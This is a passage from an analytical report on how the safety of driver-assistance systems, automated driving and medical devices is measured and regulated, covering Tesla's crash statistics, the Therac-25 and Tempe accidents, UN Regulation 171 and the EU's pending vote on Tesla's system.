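Two research bodies funded by American insurers, IIHS and HLDI, studied driver assistance systems in Nissan Rogues from 2017–2019 and BMWs from 2013–2017 (IIHS, 2024). HLDI compared insurance claims. Rogues with collision warning and automatic braking had 8 per cent fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, and ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's Level 2 system, brought no further reduction. For BMW and Mini vehicles, warning and braking reduced these claims by 13 per cent, and adding adaptive cruise control increased the reduction to 25 per cent. HLDI again detected no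 further reduction from the Level 2 system. However, many insurance claims are for minor bumps in car parks, where nobody would use lane centring, so claims data might not show a benefit on motorways.

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS looked for such a benefit in police reports from 17 states. She counted only the types of crash that a Level 2 system might prevent, and she analysed motorways separately. The results for the Rogue at first looked very good:

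| Equipment on the Rogue | Fewer rear-end crashes than with no crash-avoidance systems |
|---|---|
| Collision warning and automatic braking | 49% |
| The same, with adaptive cruise control | 54% |
| ProPILOT Assist | 62% |

Cars with both ProPILOT Assist and lane departure prevention had 44 per cent fewer lane departure crashes, while lane departure prevention alone had no significant effect.

Cicchino then checked roads where drivers were unlikely to be using the system, those with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less (*Convenience or safety system?*, 2024). Below 37 miles per hour, ProPILOT's lane centring works only when the car is following another vehicle. The apparent benefit was just as large on these roads as on motorways. A system that is switched off can't prevent crashes, so something else about these cars or their owners must have been responsible.

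Headlights were one likely cause, since the differences were largest in the dark and Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have the better of two kinds of headlight. Other IIHS research found that such headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15 per cent. In the BMWs, lane centring made no significant difference to lane departure crashes on any type of road. In an earlier bulletin, HLDI had interpreted the first insurance figures as evidence that ProPILOT was preventing crashes, but had called for more research into how. The later research makes that interpretation doubtful.

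It makes sense that automatic braking shows a clear benefit when supervised steering does not. Automatic braking acts rarely, for a second or two in an emergency, so drivers have little chance to become dependent on it. Lane centring acts continuously and changes what the driver does, so any crashes it prevents have to be weighed against those that happen because the driver has stopped paying attention. Drivers also use it on only some journeys, mostly on motorways, where crashes are already rare for the distance travelled.

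IIHS's president, David Harkey, puts partial automation in the same category as power windows and heated seats. The evidence supports him to the extent that nobody has shown a safety benefit, but it doesn't rule one out. The cars in the IIHS study were 5 to 11 years old, and newer systems may be better. PARTS included newer cars and still found about the same reduction with lane centring as with lane keeping alone.

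### Tesla's crash statistics

Tesla's cars transmit whether the driver-assistance system was on when they crashed, which is information that PARTS and IIHS lacked. In 2025, Tesla executives said that cars using Full Self-Driving (Supervised) were ten times safer than human drivers. Reuters (2026) asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review the calculation behind this claim, and ten called it misleading marketing.

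The largest error was that Tesla counted crashes that set off an airbag for its own cars, but crashes after which a vehicle was towed for the national average. Airbags do not deploy in many crashes that lead to a tow, so the national figure includes many milder crashes. When Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, repeated the calculation using airbag crashes for both, the ratio fell from ten to about three.

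Tesla defends the tow-away data by arguing that other federal sources mostly cover either minor damage or deaths, and that tow-away crashes are closest in severity to the major collisions it records. But Reuters points out that the same federal data record whether an airbag deployed. That is a better measure, and without it the tow-away data would be a reasonable compromise.

Benedetti does not conclude that the system makes a car three times safer, because other differences remain. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average American vehicle is 12.8 years old. Most carmakers added automatic braking and blind-spot warning between the years when vehicles of those two ages were built. The PARTS figures for lane centring show how large the effect of newer cars and different owners can be.

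Tesla prefers to compare its own cars with the system on to its own cars with a person driving. This removes most of the difference in age and equipment, but drivers still choose when to switch the system on. Suppose, as an invented example, that the system has no effect on safety, and that there is one crash per 10 million kilometres on easy stretches of road and one per 2 million on difficult ones. Drivers do 90 per cent of their assisted driving on easy stretches, but only 40 per cent of their unassisted driving. The crash rates are then 0.14 per million kilometres with the system on and 0.34 with it off, so driving with the system looks 2.4 times as safe even though the system has no effect. Tesla separates motorways from other roads, which helps, but each category still contains easy and difficult stretches.

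Tesla also has to decide which crashes to attribute to the system. It counts those that happen while the system is on or within five seconds after it goes off. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, quotes Tesla's explanation that this allows for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control. NHTSA requires carmakers to report crashes up to 30 seconds after the system goes off. If the system drifts towards a barrier and the driver takes over but still hits it eight seconds later, Tesla's statistics treat the crash as manual driving. The 30-second rule would include that crash, but it also includes crashes that the driver alone caused after taking over. Publishing both counts would show how much the choice of time limit changes the results.

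Some crashes may be missing from the data. Senator Markey's office (2026) notes in a letter to NHTSA that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that is supposed to report it. The data also leave out near misses, such as those in videos that former Tesla employees described to Reuters, in which drivers took over at the last second because the system had not recognised people on a crossing.

Tesla accepts that its assumptions may make its estimate of the national average too high or too low, but still calls the improvement in safety "clear and undeniable". It bases that claim mainly on the comparison within its own fleet, which does not remove the effect of drivers' choices.

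Tesla's critics find some of its data useful. Koopman approves of counting crashes regardless of who was to blame, because passengers are hurt either way. Benedetti's corrected ratio fairly describes the difference between two groups of cars, though it can't show what causes it. Outside researchers could make much better comparisons if they knew the distances driven by road type, weather and software version.

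NHTSA collects reports of crashes involving Level 2 systems but, as Senator Markey's office complains, does not require carmakers to state how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel. NHTSA designed the reports as an early warning of defects, and a list of crashes may be enough for that purpose.

Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla gave its American safety statistics to Swedish and Dutch authorities while seeking approval. A Norwegian agency told drivers, in emails seen by Reuters, that these statistics indicate greater safety than the data under review in Europe do.

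### Insulin pumps outside the trial

The field record for automated insulin delivery is easier to interpret because a randomised trial came first. Marc Breton and Boris Kovatchev (2021), in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, analysed data uploaded by 9,010 people using the same kind of system that Brown and colleagues tested in the trial. The median share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dl rose from 64 per cent before they started using it to 74 per cent over the following year, about the same improvement as in the trial.

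The analysis included only people who had kept using the system for at least a year and uploaded their data. It leaves out anyone who gave up after a frightening night, so the improvement would be weak evidence on its own. The trial rules out the most obvious objection, that only enthusiasts improve, and the field data show that the improvement lasts for a year among thousands of people who had no trial staff to call.

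But glucose readings can't show how often a pump injures somebody. The 9,010 users contributed roughly 160 times as many patient-years as the automated group in the trial. If someone had recorded every case of severe hypoglycaemia among them, that would be enough to put a much tighter limit on its rate.

For some implants, registries list everyone who receives one. Kirkfeldt and colleagues (2014) used the Danish pacemaker register to follow 5,918 people who had an operation to implant or replace a heart device. Within six months, 562 of them (9.5 per cent) had at least one complication, such as an infection, bleeding or a wire that moved. These harms come from the surgery and the hardware, so the proofs about pacemaker timing do not cover them.

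### Injury reports without a count of users

For most medical devices in the United States, the main public record is MAUDE, the FDA's database of adverse events. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. The database contains duplicates and misses some events, and many reports don't establish whether the device was at fault.

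The database also doesn't record how many people use each device. If one pump has 500 injury reports and 500,000 users, and another has 100 reports and 20,000 users, the second has five times as many reports per user. The Associated Press found in 2018 that insulin pumps had more reports than any other type of device over the previous decade. That could mean that pumps are unusually dangerous, or that many people wear them day and night and manufacturers report every failure. The number of reports isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the FDA warns against using it to calculate rates.

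A report can still reveal a fault that nobody had thought of. In 2024, Tandem recalled a version of the iPhone app for its insulin pump. The app kept crashing and restarting, and each restart made the pump exchange more data with the phone. This drained the pump's battery until the pump stopped delivering insulin. By mid-April, the FDA knew of 224 injuries and no deaths. A proof about the dosing algorithm would not have revealed the fault, because it would have assumed that the pump had power and its model probably would not have included the phone.

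In November 2025, Abbott recalled some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors, all from one production line, because they gave readings that were too low. Someone who sees a false low reading may eat sugar or skip a dose of insulin, and an automated pump that receives one may withhold insulin. If this goes on long enough, the person can develop ketoacidosis. Abbott had received 736 reports of serious adverse events that might be connected with the fault, 57 of them in the United States, and seven reports of deaths, all outside the United States.

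Abbott estimated that about 3 million of the affected sensors had gone to the United States. None of the seven people who died was wearing one of those sensors, so it would be wrong to divide the deaths by this number. The 57 injuries reported in the United States amount to about one per 53,000 sensors, but this figure is rough because people had not yet used all of the sensors, some injuries went unreported, and some of those reported may have had other causes.

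Chen and colleagues' proof about an insulin controller assumes a limit on sensor error. If a faulty sensor's error exceeds that limit, the proof no longer applies to the person wearing the device. Only measurements of real sensors, continued after they go on sale, can show how often this happens.

### Therac-25: the operator who typed too quickly

Accident investigators start with an injury and work backwards. They can establish that a particular sequence of events is possible, and often which change would have interrupted it. They usually can't say how often the sequence occurs, because they have no count of the times it began and nobody was hurt.

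The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, installed at eleven hospitals in the United States and Canada. Between 1985 and 1987, it gave massive overdoses to at least six people, and at least three of them died as a result. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

The machine could treat a patient with electrons, using a weak beam that magnets spread over the skin. It could also produce X-rays, by firing a beam about a hundred times as strong at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. The strong beam without the target in place would be extremely dangerous, and in Tyler, Texas, this happened twice in 1986:

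1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, and the software began to set the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds.
2. She noticed the error, moved the cursor back up the screen, changed "x" to "e" for electrons and finished within those eight seconds.
3. One part of the software registered the change and moved the turntable to the position for electrons. Another part missed it and left the beam at the strength for X-rays.
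4. When she started the treatment, the unprotected beam hit the patient. The screen showed only "Malfunction 54".

The manufacturer, AECL, could not reproduce the fault at first. The hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced it by practising the correction until they could enter it fast enough. A tester typing carefully would never have found the fault, but an experienced operator was likely to encounter it eventually.

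AECL corrected this, but another overdose followed in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. The software checked the turntable's position only when a counter was not zero. The counter could hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam could fire with the turntable in the wrong place.

A proof could have caught both faults. The short specification would say that the strong beam never fires unless the target is in its path. A model checker that allowed keystrokes at any moment, as Kim and colleagues did for their infusion pump, would have found the fault triggered by the quick correction. The counter fault is harder to catch. If engineers had modelled the counter as an ordinary whole number, it would have kept growing and never returned to zero, so the model would have passed. Only a proof about the program itself,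 including the size of its variables, would have revealed it.

A simple mechanical safeguard would also have prevented the injuries. The previous model, the Therac-20, had the same editing fault, but separate hardware stopped the beam from firing, so nobody was hurt. AECL removed that hardware from the Therac-25 and relied on the software. Its safety analysis put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, without any evidence to support that figure.

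### Tempe: 5.6 seconds

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test an automated driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A test driver was supposed to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019), in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data:

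| Seconds before impact | Behaviour of the system |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object that is not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" several times |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as unknown again and plans to steer around her |
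| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle entering the car's path, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, the car starts to slow and an alarm sounds |
| 0 | The car hits her at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h) |

At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour and was roughly 110 metres away. With half a second to respond and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, it could have stopped in 38 metres, just over a third of that distance.

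The software did not use that time. Each time it reclassified her, it erased the record of where she had been and treated her as something that had just appeared, although she was walking steadily across the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing. Uber had added the one-second delay so that the car would not brake violently at false alarms, and relied on the test driver to respond to real hazards, but the driver had been looking at a phone. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking while its system was driving.

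A following-distance proof would have exposed the delay, because the formula requires a response time and engineers would have had to justify the extra second. Removing the delay alone would not have prevented the collision, since the car was already too close to stop when 1.2 seconds remained before impact, but it would have hit Herzberg at a much lower speed.

The earlier error was in perception, which such a proof assumes is correct. Fulton and colleagues suggest requiring that objects keep their identity from one image to the next, and a runtime monitor for that requirement could have raised an alarm several seconds earlier. The specification was also at fault because it made no provision for people crossing elsewhere, so software verified perfectly against it could still have failed to account for her.

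### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA is investigating a possible weakness in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) that affects far more cars. The system relies on cameras. When they can't see well, four things have to go right:

1. Software that Tesla calls "degradation detection" has to recognise that the image is poor.
2. It has to warn the driver.
3. The warning has to come early enough.
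4. The driver has to notice the danger and brake or steer.

In low sun near Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, a Tesla Model Y hit and killed a woman who had stopped to help at an earlier accident. That crash prompted much of the inquiry that NHTSA opened in October 2024 on the basis of four crashes. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry in March 2026 to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, by which time it knew of nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA is examining whether the software recognises glare, dust and similar conditions and warns drivers appropriately. It has not announced a conclusion.

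An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese report based on the American site Electrek, describes 24 requests for information that NHTSA sent to Tesla in July. One concerns an internal document whose title translates as "radar saves us"; Tesla stopped fitting forward radar to its Model 3 and Model Y in 2021. Another concerns a 2024 change that turned the warning about poor visibility from red to yellow and removed its sound. If the report is accurate, the request about the warning is especially relevant, because drivers responded much faster to sound in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined.

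Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles is about one per 356,000, but that rate is almost useless for judging the danger. Judging it requires knowing how far people drove with the system on while the cameras were impaired, and nobody has published that distance. The rise from four known crashes to nine doesn't show that the system got worse, since people drove more with it during that time and investigators were looking for such cases.

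A perception contract could have specified how much glare or fog the cameras can tolerate. The proof would then have depended on a monitor to detect when conditions exceed that limit, and whether the monitor can do so is in dispute. The specification could also cover timing. At 108 km/h, a driver who takes 2.14 seconds to respond and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 120 metres to stop. A warning given 80 metres from the obstacle is too late for that driver, even though the monitor has detected the excessive glare or fog.

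Investigators often can't be sure that the system was on. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving engaged. According to Digital Trends, investigators had not confirmed this independently, though they might be able to from the car's logs. It would therefore be premature to add this crash to the nine.

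### Two cars that stopped in live lanes

In October 2025, two people died when other vehicles hit their stationary Teslas from behind. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) relays Electrek's account of both crashes. On 6 October, at about 9.25 pm, a 2020 Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. A lorry clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry. On 31 October, just after 3 am, another 2020 Model 3 stopped on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona, and a pickup truck hit it.

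Tesla confirmed in its reports to NHTSA that each car was stationary and had a driver-assistance system engaged. It withheld the description of the crash, the software version and the conditions the system was designed for, calling them confidential business information.

Without those details, several explanations remain possible. The system may have braked for something that wasn't there. It may have stopped, as designed, because the driver had fallen ill or asleep and did not respond to warnings. There may have been a real obstacle or a mechanical fault. The published facts show that both cars stopped with the system engaged. They do not show whether the system caused the stops or how often this happens to other cars.

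The proofs about following distance would not have ruled out either crash. Loos and colleagues allow a stopped car to stay where it is, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety makes the driver behind responsible for keeping enough distance. A car standing in the middle lane of a dark motorway therefore meets the conditions of both proofs. To rule out these crashes, engineers would have to specify where and for how long a car may stop, which is itself a difficult design problem.

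## What regulators accept as evidence

NHTSA can read the details that Tesla kept out of the public reports on the two stopped cars, but it received them only after people had died. In Europe, an authority examines a driver-assistance system before anyone can use it, and the FDA does the same for most devices whose failure could seriously injure a patient. The regimes accept different kinds of evidence, but none of them requires a formal guarantee:

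| Regime | Who decides, and when | Evidence | Software updates | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 171 (driver assistance) | A national approval authority, before sale | Audit of the design, track and road tests, monitoring after sale | The authority approves changes that affect the approval | Unmentioned |
| EU exemption for new vehicle technology | A national authority provisionally, then the European Commission after a vote by member states | Test results showing at least equivalent safety | The authority approves changes | Unmentioned |
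| UN rules for automated driving | A national approval authority, before sale | Audited safety management, a safety case, simulation, track and road tests, monitoring | The authority approves changes that affect the approval | Not required, but usable in the safety case |
| US vehicle rules | The manufacturer before sale, NHTSA afterwards | Compliance with federal standards, none of which covers Level 2; crash reports and defect investigations | No approval needed | Unmentioned |
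| US device rules | The FDA, before sale, except for most low-risk devices | Comparison with a device already on sale, or clinical and technical evidence | New review of significant changes, unless the FDA has agreed a plan for them | Not required, but usable in a safety case |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | A notified body (an independent certification organisation), before sale, except for most low-risk devices | Technical documents, risk management, clinical evaluation | The notified body reviews significant changes | Unmentioned |
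| EU rules for non-medical robots | Usually the manufacturer, before sale | Risk assessment, usually following published standards | The manufacturer reassesses the risks | Unmentioned |

A manufacturer can still offer a proof voluntarily. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in a car's electronics and software, recommends formal verification for software in its two highest risk categories, though carmakers may use other methods. None of the regimes in the table guarantees less testing in return for a proof.

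### Driver engagement under UN Regulation 171

UN Regulation 171 covers cars, buses and lorries with Level 2 systems. A manufacturer seeks approval from the authority of one country, and the other countries that apply the regulation accept the result.

Much of the text concerns the driver. The system may become active only if the driver is in the seat with the belt fastened and the car can monitor them. The car must detect whether their hands are on the wheel and where they are looking, and looking at the instrument panel counts as looking away. UNECE sets time limits for the car's reaction to a driver who looks away at more than 10 km/h. At 108 km/h, a car that uses all the permitted time covers these distances:

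| Seconds since the driver looked away | Required reaction | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | A request to look at the road | 150 m |
| 8 | A stronger request, always with sound or vibration | 240 m |
| 13 | An instruction to take control immediately | 390 m |
| 18 | The car begins to bring itself to a safe stop | 540 m |

Drivers may take their hands off the wheel for 5 seconds before the first request to put them back, or for 10 if the car detects that they are watching the road. A look back at the road can count as renewed attention after a fifth of a second, but manufacturers need a strategy for drivers who keep glancing away. If ignored warnings lead the car to start an emergency stop more than once, the system must stay off for the rest of the journey.

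These limits can't prevent every crash caused by inattention. In Tempe, radar detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. If a driver looked away 5.6 seconds before a collision, a car that waited the full 5 seconds would give its first warning 0.6 seconds before impact. The warnings also wouldn't have helped the drivers on the test track who crashed while looking at the obstacle.

### System limits, distances and monitoring

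The manufacturer must also describe the conditions in which the system can work, which UNECE calls its boundaries. The car must aim to detect when it crosses a boundary. When it detects this, it must tell the driver immediately and withdraw its help in a controllable way. If it detects a boundary ahead, it must give the driver notice. For any boundary the car cannot detect, the manufacturer must convince the authority that the system remains safe.

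The list of boundaries is the closest thing in the regulation to the assumptions of a proof. NHTSA's inquiry into glare, fog and dust concerns this kind of boundary. The European rule leaves it to the authority to judge how reliably a car must recognise such conditions.

The requirements for following distance are loose enough that an approved car may follow much more closely than the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety proof allows. A car can meet them by displaying the chosen gap, or by telling the driver when the setting is below 2 seconds. At 108 km/h, 2 seconds is 60 metres, whereas the example for the proof required 79 metres with a computer's response time and 127 with an attentive driver's.

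The rule for lane changes is precise enough to verify formally. A system must be designed so that a vehicle approaching from behind in the new lane does not have to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared, and so that the gap never falls below the distance the assisted car travels in one second. If the car has had the whole of the approaching vehicle in view for at least a second while moving towards the line, the calculation assumes that the other driver starts braking 0.4 seconds after the car begins to cross it. Otherwise the delay is 1.4 seconds. If the car travels at speed *v* and the approaching vehicle is faster by Δ, the required gap with the shorter delay is

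0.4·Δ + Δ²/(2·3) + *v*·1.

For a car at 100 km/h and a vehicle approaching at 130, this gives 3.3 + 11.6 + 27.8, or about 43 metres. If the car detects nothing behind it, it must still assume that a vehicle is approaching just beyond the range of its sensors, at the speed limit or 130 km/h, whichever is lower. A car changing lanes at 80 km/h on a road with a limit of 130 therefore needs sensors that reach at least 60 metres behind it. Pek and colleagues use the same worst-case reasoning in online verification. UNECE asks the manufacturer only to demonstrate how the design implements the rule, although engineers could prove that a controller obeys it.

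For most other situations, UNECE requires that the driver remain able to control the car's actions, allowing for the driver's reaction time, but it doesn't specify what that time is. A manufacturer and an authority could agree on 1 second or on 3.

UNECE acknowledges that tests cannot cover every situation, so the approval authority combines tests on tracks and public roads with an audit of the manufacturer's documents and the manufacturer's own monitoring of cars in use. An annex sets out how to judge whether a simulation is credible. Each vehicle has an identifier for the software that matters to its approval, so an authority can tell which version it approved.

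For monitoring, UNECE defines a "safety-critical occurrence" as a collision that happens while the system is on and in which somebody needs medical assistance or an airbag or similar restraint deploys. "On" includes stand-by, so a crash can count even after the driver has braked and taken over. The definition excludes near misses, but if RDW had used it for the 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands, readers would know what "without any relevant incidents" meant.

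### Hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the car

The original regulation has blank paragraphs, marked "reserved", for hands-off driving and for manoeuvres that the system starts by itself. Countries have since filled them in by amendment. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises the latest amendments, the 02 series. These amendments let the car start manoeuvres on roads other than motorways, and while it is not making the usual requests to hold the wheel. In return, manufacturers must monitor drivers more closely, run a safety management system, and send authorities regular reports and reports of safety-critical occurrences.

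A separate proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would let cars approved under the earlier 01 series omit hands-on requests at up to 130 km/h on "highway-like" roads. It also clarifies how repeatable test results must be when the software does not follow fixed rules, as with neural networks, whose output can change because of a small difference between two test runs.

The original text already specified at least 3 seconds' notice, where possible, before a manoeuvre that the car starts. In the earlier hypothetical distribution of takeover times, which averages 2.5 seconds, about a quarter of drivers take longer than 3 seconds. Cancelling a lane change may be easier than taking over in an emergency, so this comparison could be too pessimistic.

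In January 2026, the UN working party on automated vehicles discussed the 02 series. Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring but was concerned that the extensions for hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and whether anyone had carried out evaluations or surveys before amending them again. Norway raised a similar question.

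The chair of the drafting group replied that each new series of amendments added uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the previous one. This explains the frequent amendments but does not provide the evidence China asked for. The working party's chair then said that it would welcome safety data from all delegations. The available experiments are also not enough to settle the matter. For example, the Super Cruise study of automated lane changes had 12 drivers.

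The working party adopted the draft anyway. The responsible UN committee adopted it in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026). After countries receive formal notice, amendments go through a six-month period, as a United Nations notification (2025) about earlier changes shows. The 02 series is therefore very unlikely to take effect before 2027.

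### Self-certification and recall in the United States

American law does not require type approval for cars. A manufacturer certifies that its cars meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA may later buy some and test them. None of those standards covers Level 2 driving. A company can send its customers new driving software overnight without any outside test. TechCentral.ie's *Tesla’s Christmas wish* notes that new features reach American drivers first because nobody there has to approve them in advance.

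The standards can be strict about the parts they do cover. For example, they require a physical brake pedal, but Tesla has begun producing a robotaxi without pedals or a steering wheel. According to stol.it's *Tesla verabschiedet sich in Europa vom Namen „Full Self-Driving“*, this has led to a dispute with the authorities because Tesla did not apply for an exemption. Poor judgement by the software that steers the car breaks no specific standard, so it is harder to identify as a breach than a missing pedal.

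NHTSA can act against such software only by treating it as a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars in the United States because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse by drivers. The remedy was a software update. In April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked, partly because cars that had received it had crashed.

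European and American regulators differ mainly in who has to produce the evidence. A European authority can refuse approval until the manufacturer shows that a system is acceptable, while NHTSA has to show that it is not, often without knowing how far people have driven with it. The American approach yields more experience sooner, and a software recall can repair millions of cars within days, but some people are injured in the process, including people who never chose to use the system.

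### Tesla's application in Europe

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) did not fit the existing European rules, so RDW used the exemption for new technology in Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858. This exemption requires the manufacturer to describe the effects on safety and provide test results showing at least an equivalent level of protection. After 18 months of testing, RDW granted a provisional approval on 10 April 2026. It was valid only in the Netherlands, but other countries could recognise it, and the European Commission can extend it to the whole EU if enough member states agree.

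RDW's test runs were too short to measure equivalence directly in terms of deaths. Such a measurement needs 600 million kilometres, and 3,000 hours of driving at an assumed average of 60 km/h would cover only 180,000. RDW's conclusion therefore had to rest on engineering judgement about the design, the scenarios it tested and the driver's supervision.

Outsiders cannot check that judgement, because RDW has not published its criteria or test results and the committee of member states meets in private. The road-safety group ETSC raised these objections in its *Q&A* (2026), published on 1 December and summarised in Italian by SicurAUTO.it's *TAD Tesla (ex FSD)* (2026). ETSC considers Article 39 the wrong procedure for such an important decision and would rather see UN Regulation 171 developed openly. An authority may have good reason to keep some test scenarios secret, since a manufacturer could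 tune its software to them, but it could still publish its criteria and the number of failures.

ETSC also points out that the earlier exemption for Ford's BlueCruise covered only certain motorways. Tesla's system works on far more types of road and reached existing cars as a software update. Tesla says more than 70,000 drivers in the first five countries were using it by 1 September.

Eleven countries have recognised the Dutch approval, most recently Italy on 19 November. RDW allows drivers to take their hands off the wheel as long as they watch the road, but Italy has told its drivers to keep their hands on it. Evidence from one country may therefore not fully apply in the other, even though the software is the same.

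### The speed margin

The sharpest dispute concerned a setting that let the car exceed the speed limit by up to 50 per cent. In June, Sweden asked the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed this ability. France raised concerns about speeding and drivers' attention. Germany's transport minister, Steffen Bilger, later supported approval after an agreement that limited the margin to 10 per cent and left drivers fully responsible. RDW announced on 3 November that it had approved the change (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*).

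The lower margin makes a large difference in a crash. Take a road with a limit of 50 km/h, a driver who needs 2.14 seconds to respond (the average in the Level 2 experiments) and braking at 8 metres per second squared:

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Speed on reaching an obstacle 42 metres away |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h (the limit) | 42 m | The car stops just in time |
| 55 km/h (10 per cent over) | 47 m | About 34 km/h |
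| 75 km/h (50 per cent over) | 72 m | 75 km/h, because the driver has not yet braked |

The cut therefore removes the worst case, but a car travelling at 55 can still hit someone it would have missed at 50. The cut also does not meet Sweden's original condition. UNECE's text prohibits any default setting that makes the car exceed the limit it has detected, whether by 10 per cent or 50. Drivers may set a higher speed by hand, but the car must slow down when it detects a lower limit, so the excess does not carry over automatically. Tesla could keep its margin only if the exemption covered it.

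The system's name also changed, from "FSD" to Tesla Assisted Driving. UNECE's introduction advises against marketing terms that national authorities have judged misleading, and in October the German ministry called "FSD" somewhat misleading. The ministry says Tesla itself offered the change, while Electrek, an American news site quoted in Infobae's *La Unión Europea podría votar el 15 de diciembre* (2026), reports that Germany obtained it in return for its support.

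### The possible vote on 15 December

Member states discussed the application on 30 June and 6 October without voting. The draft agenda for 15 December 2026 allots it half an hour and marks it "with possible vote" for the first time, but the committee may still postpone a decision. As of early December, the EU had neither approved nor rejected the system.

Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The twelve countries that already allow the system have 28.6 per cent, according to the calculation in Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026). Germany would raise this to 47.1 per cent, and France to 62.4. A fifteenth country would still have to add at least 2.6 per cent. If Germany joined but France did not, Spain and Poland together could supply the missing votes.

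None of the twelve has to vote in favour, as Finland's transport agency has said publicly. TechCentral.ie reports that France has said it will not authorise the system as it stands, but Tesla Mag reports that the French government has not announced a position. However, ETSC knows of no Article 39 application that the committee has ever rejected, and says that the Commission usually schedules a vote only when it expects a majority.

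If the Commission authorises the system, the approval will apply in all 27 countries. Under Article 40, the Commission must then work to adapt the rules to the new technology, which for a UN regulation means proposing an amendment. An exception made for one company could therefore become part of the general standard. If the Commission refuses, the Dutch approval and the national approvals that depend on it end after six months. Under Article 39, that period starts with a formal refusal, so a meeting that fails to reach a majority would not start it.

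The procedure has given regulators real influence. Tesla changed a setting and a name before anyone had proved that either caused a crash. TechCentral.ie reports that in Europe an authority tests every update and can refuse it. But the decisive evidence about the system's safety remains unpublished, and Reuters found that Tesla supported its application with misleading American statistics.

### The UN rules for automated driving

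On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems. The rules do not cover driver assistance, so they do not apply to Tesla's supervised system.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the forum's rules rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in use than on fixed tests with pass or fail criteria. Auditors check how the manufacturer manages safety throughout the system's life. The manufacturer must then use evidence from simulation, track tests and real roads to argue that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The car must also record safety-relevant data, and the manufacturer must keep reporting on how the car performs.

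According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, a driverless system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Before sale, a manufacturer can test this in particular situations, such as braking for a car that cuts in, but it can't measure the death rate. In the safety case, the manufacturer has to explain what the test results imply about the death rate, and monitoring after sale has to show whether that argument was right.

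This approach can accommodate a proof more easily than a list of tests can, because a manufacturer may use the proof as evidence for one of its claims. It also relies more on the judgement of whoever reviews the argument. Under the 1958 agreement on vehicle approvals, countries accept each other's decisions, so a weak review in one country could allow a car onto the roads of many others.

The same requirements exist as both UN Regulation 185 and a global technical regulation. The UN regulation belongs to the 1958 agreement, whose members include the EU countries, Japan and Britain. The global version belongs to a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, Canada and China but does not provide for mutual recognition. Each country has to bring the global version into its own system. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that the United States planned to ask for public comments on the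 draft and that China was preparing a more detailed national version.

Regulation 185 should enter into force at the end of January 2027. The legal notice (United Nations, 2026) is dated 30 July 2026 and gives countries six months to object. More than a fifth of the 62 parties, or at least 13, would have to object to stop the regulation. A UN official in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* also expects January 2027, but UN News gives an earlier date, roughly one month after adoption.

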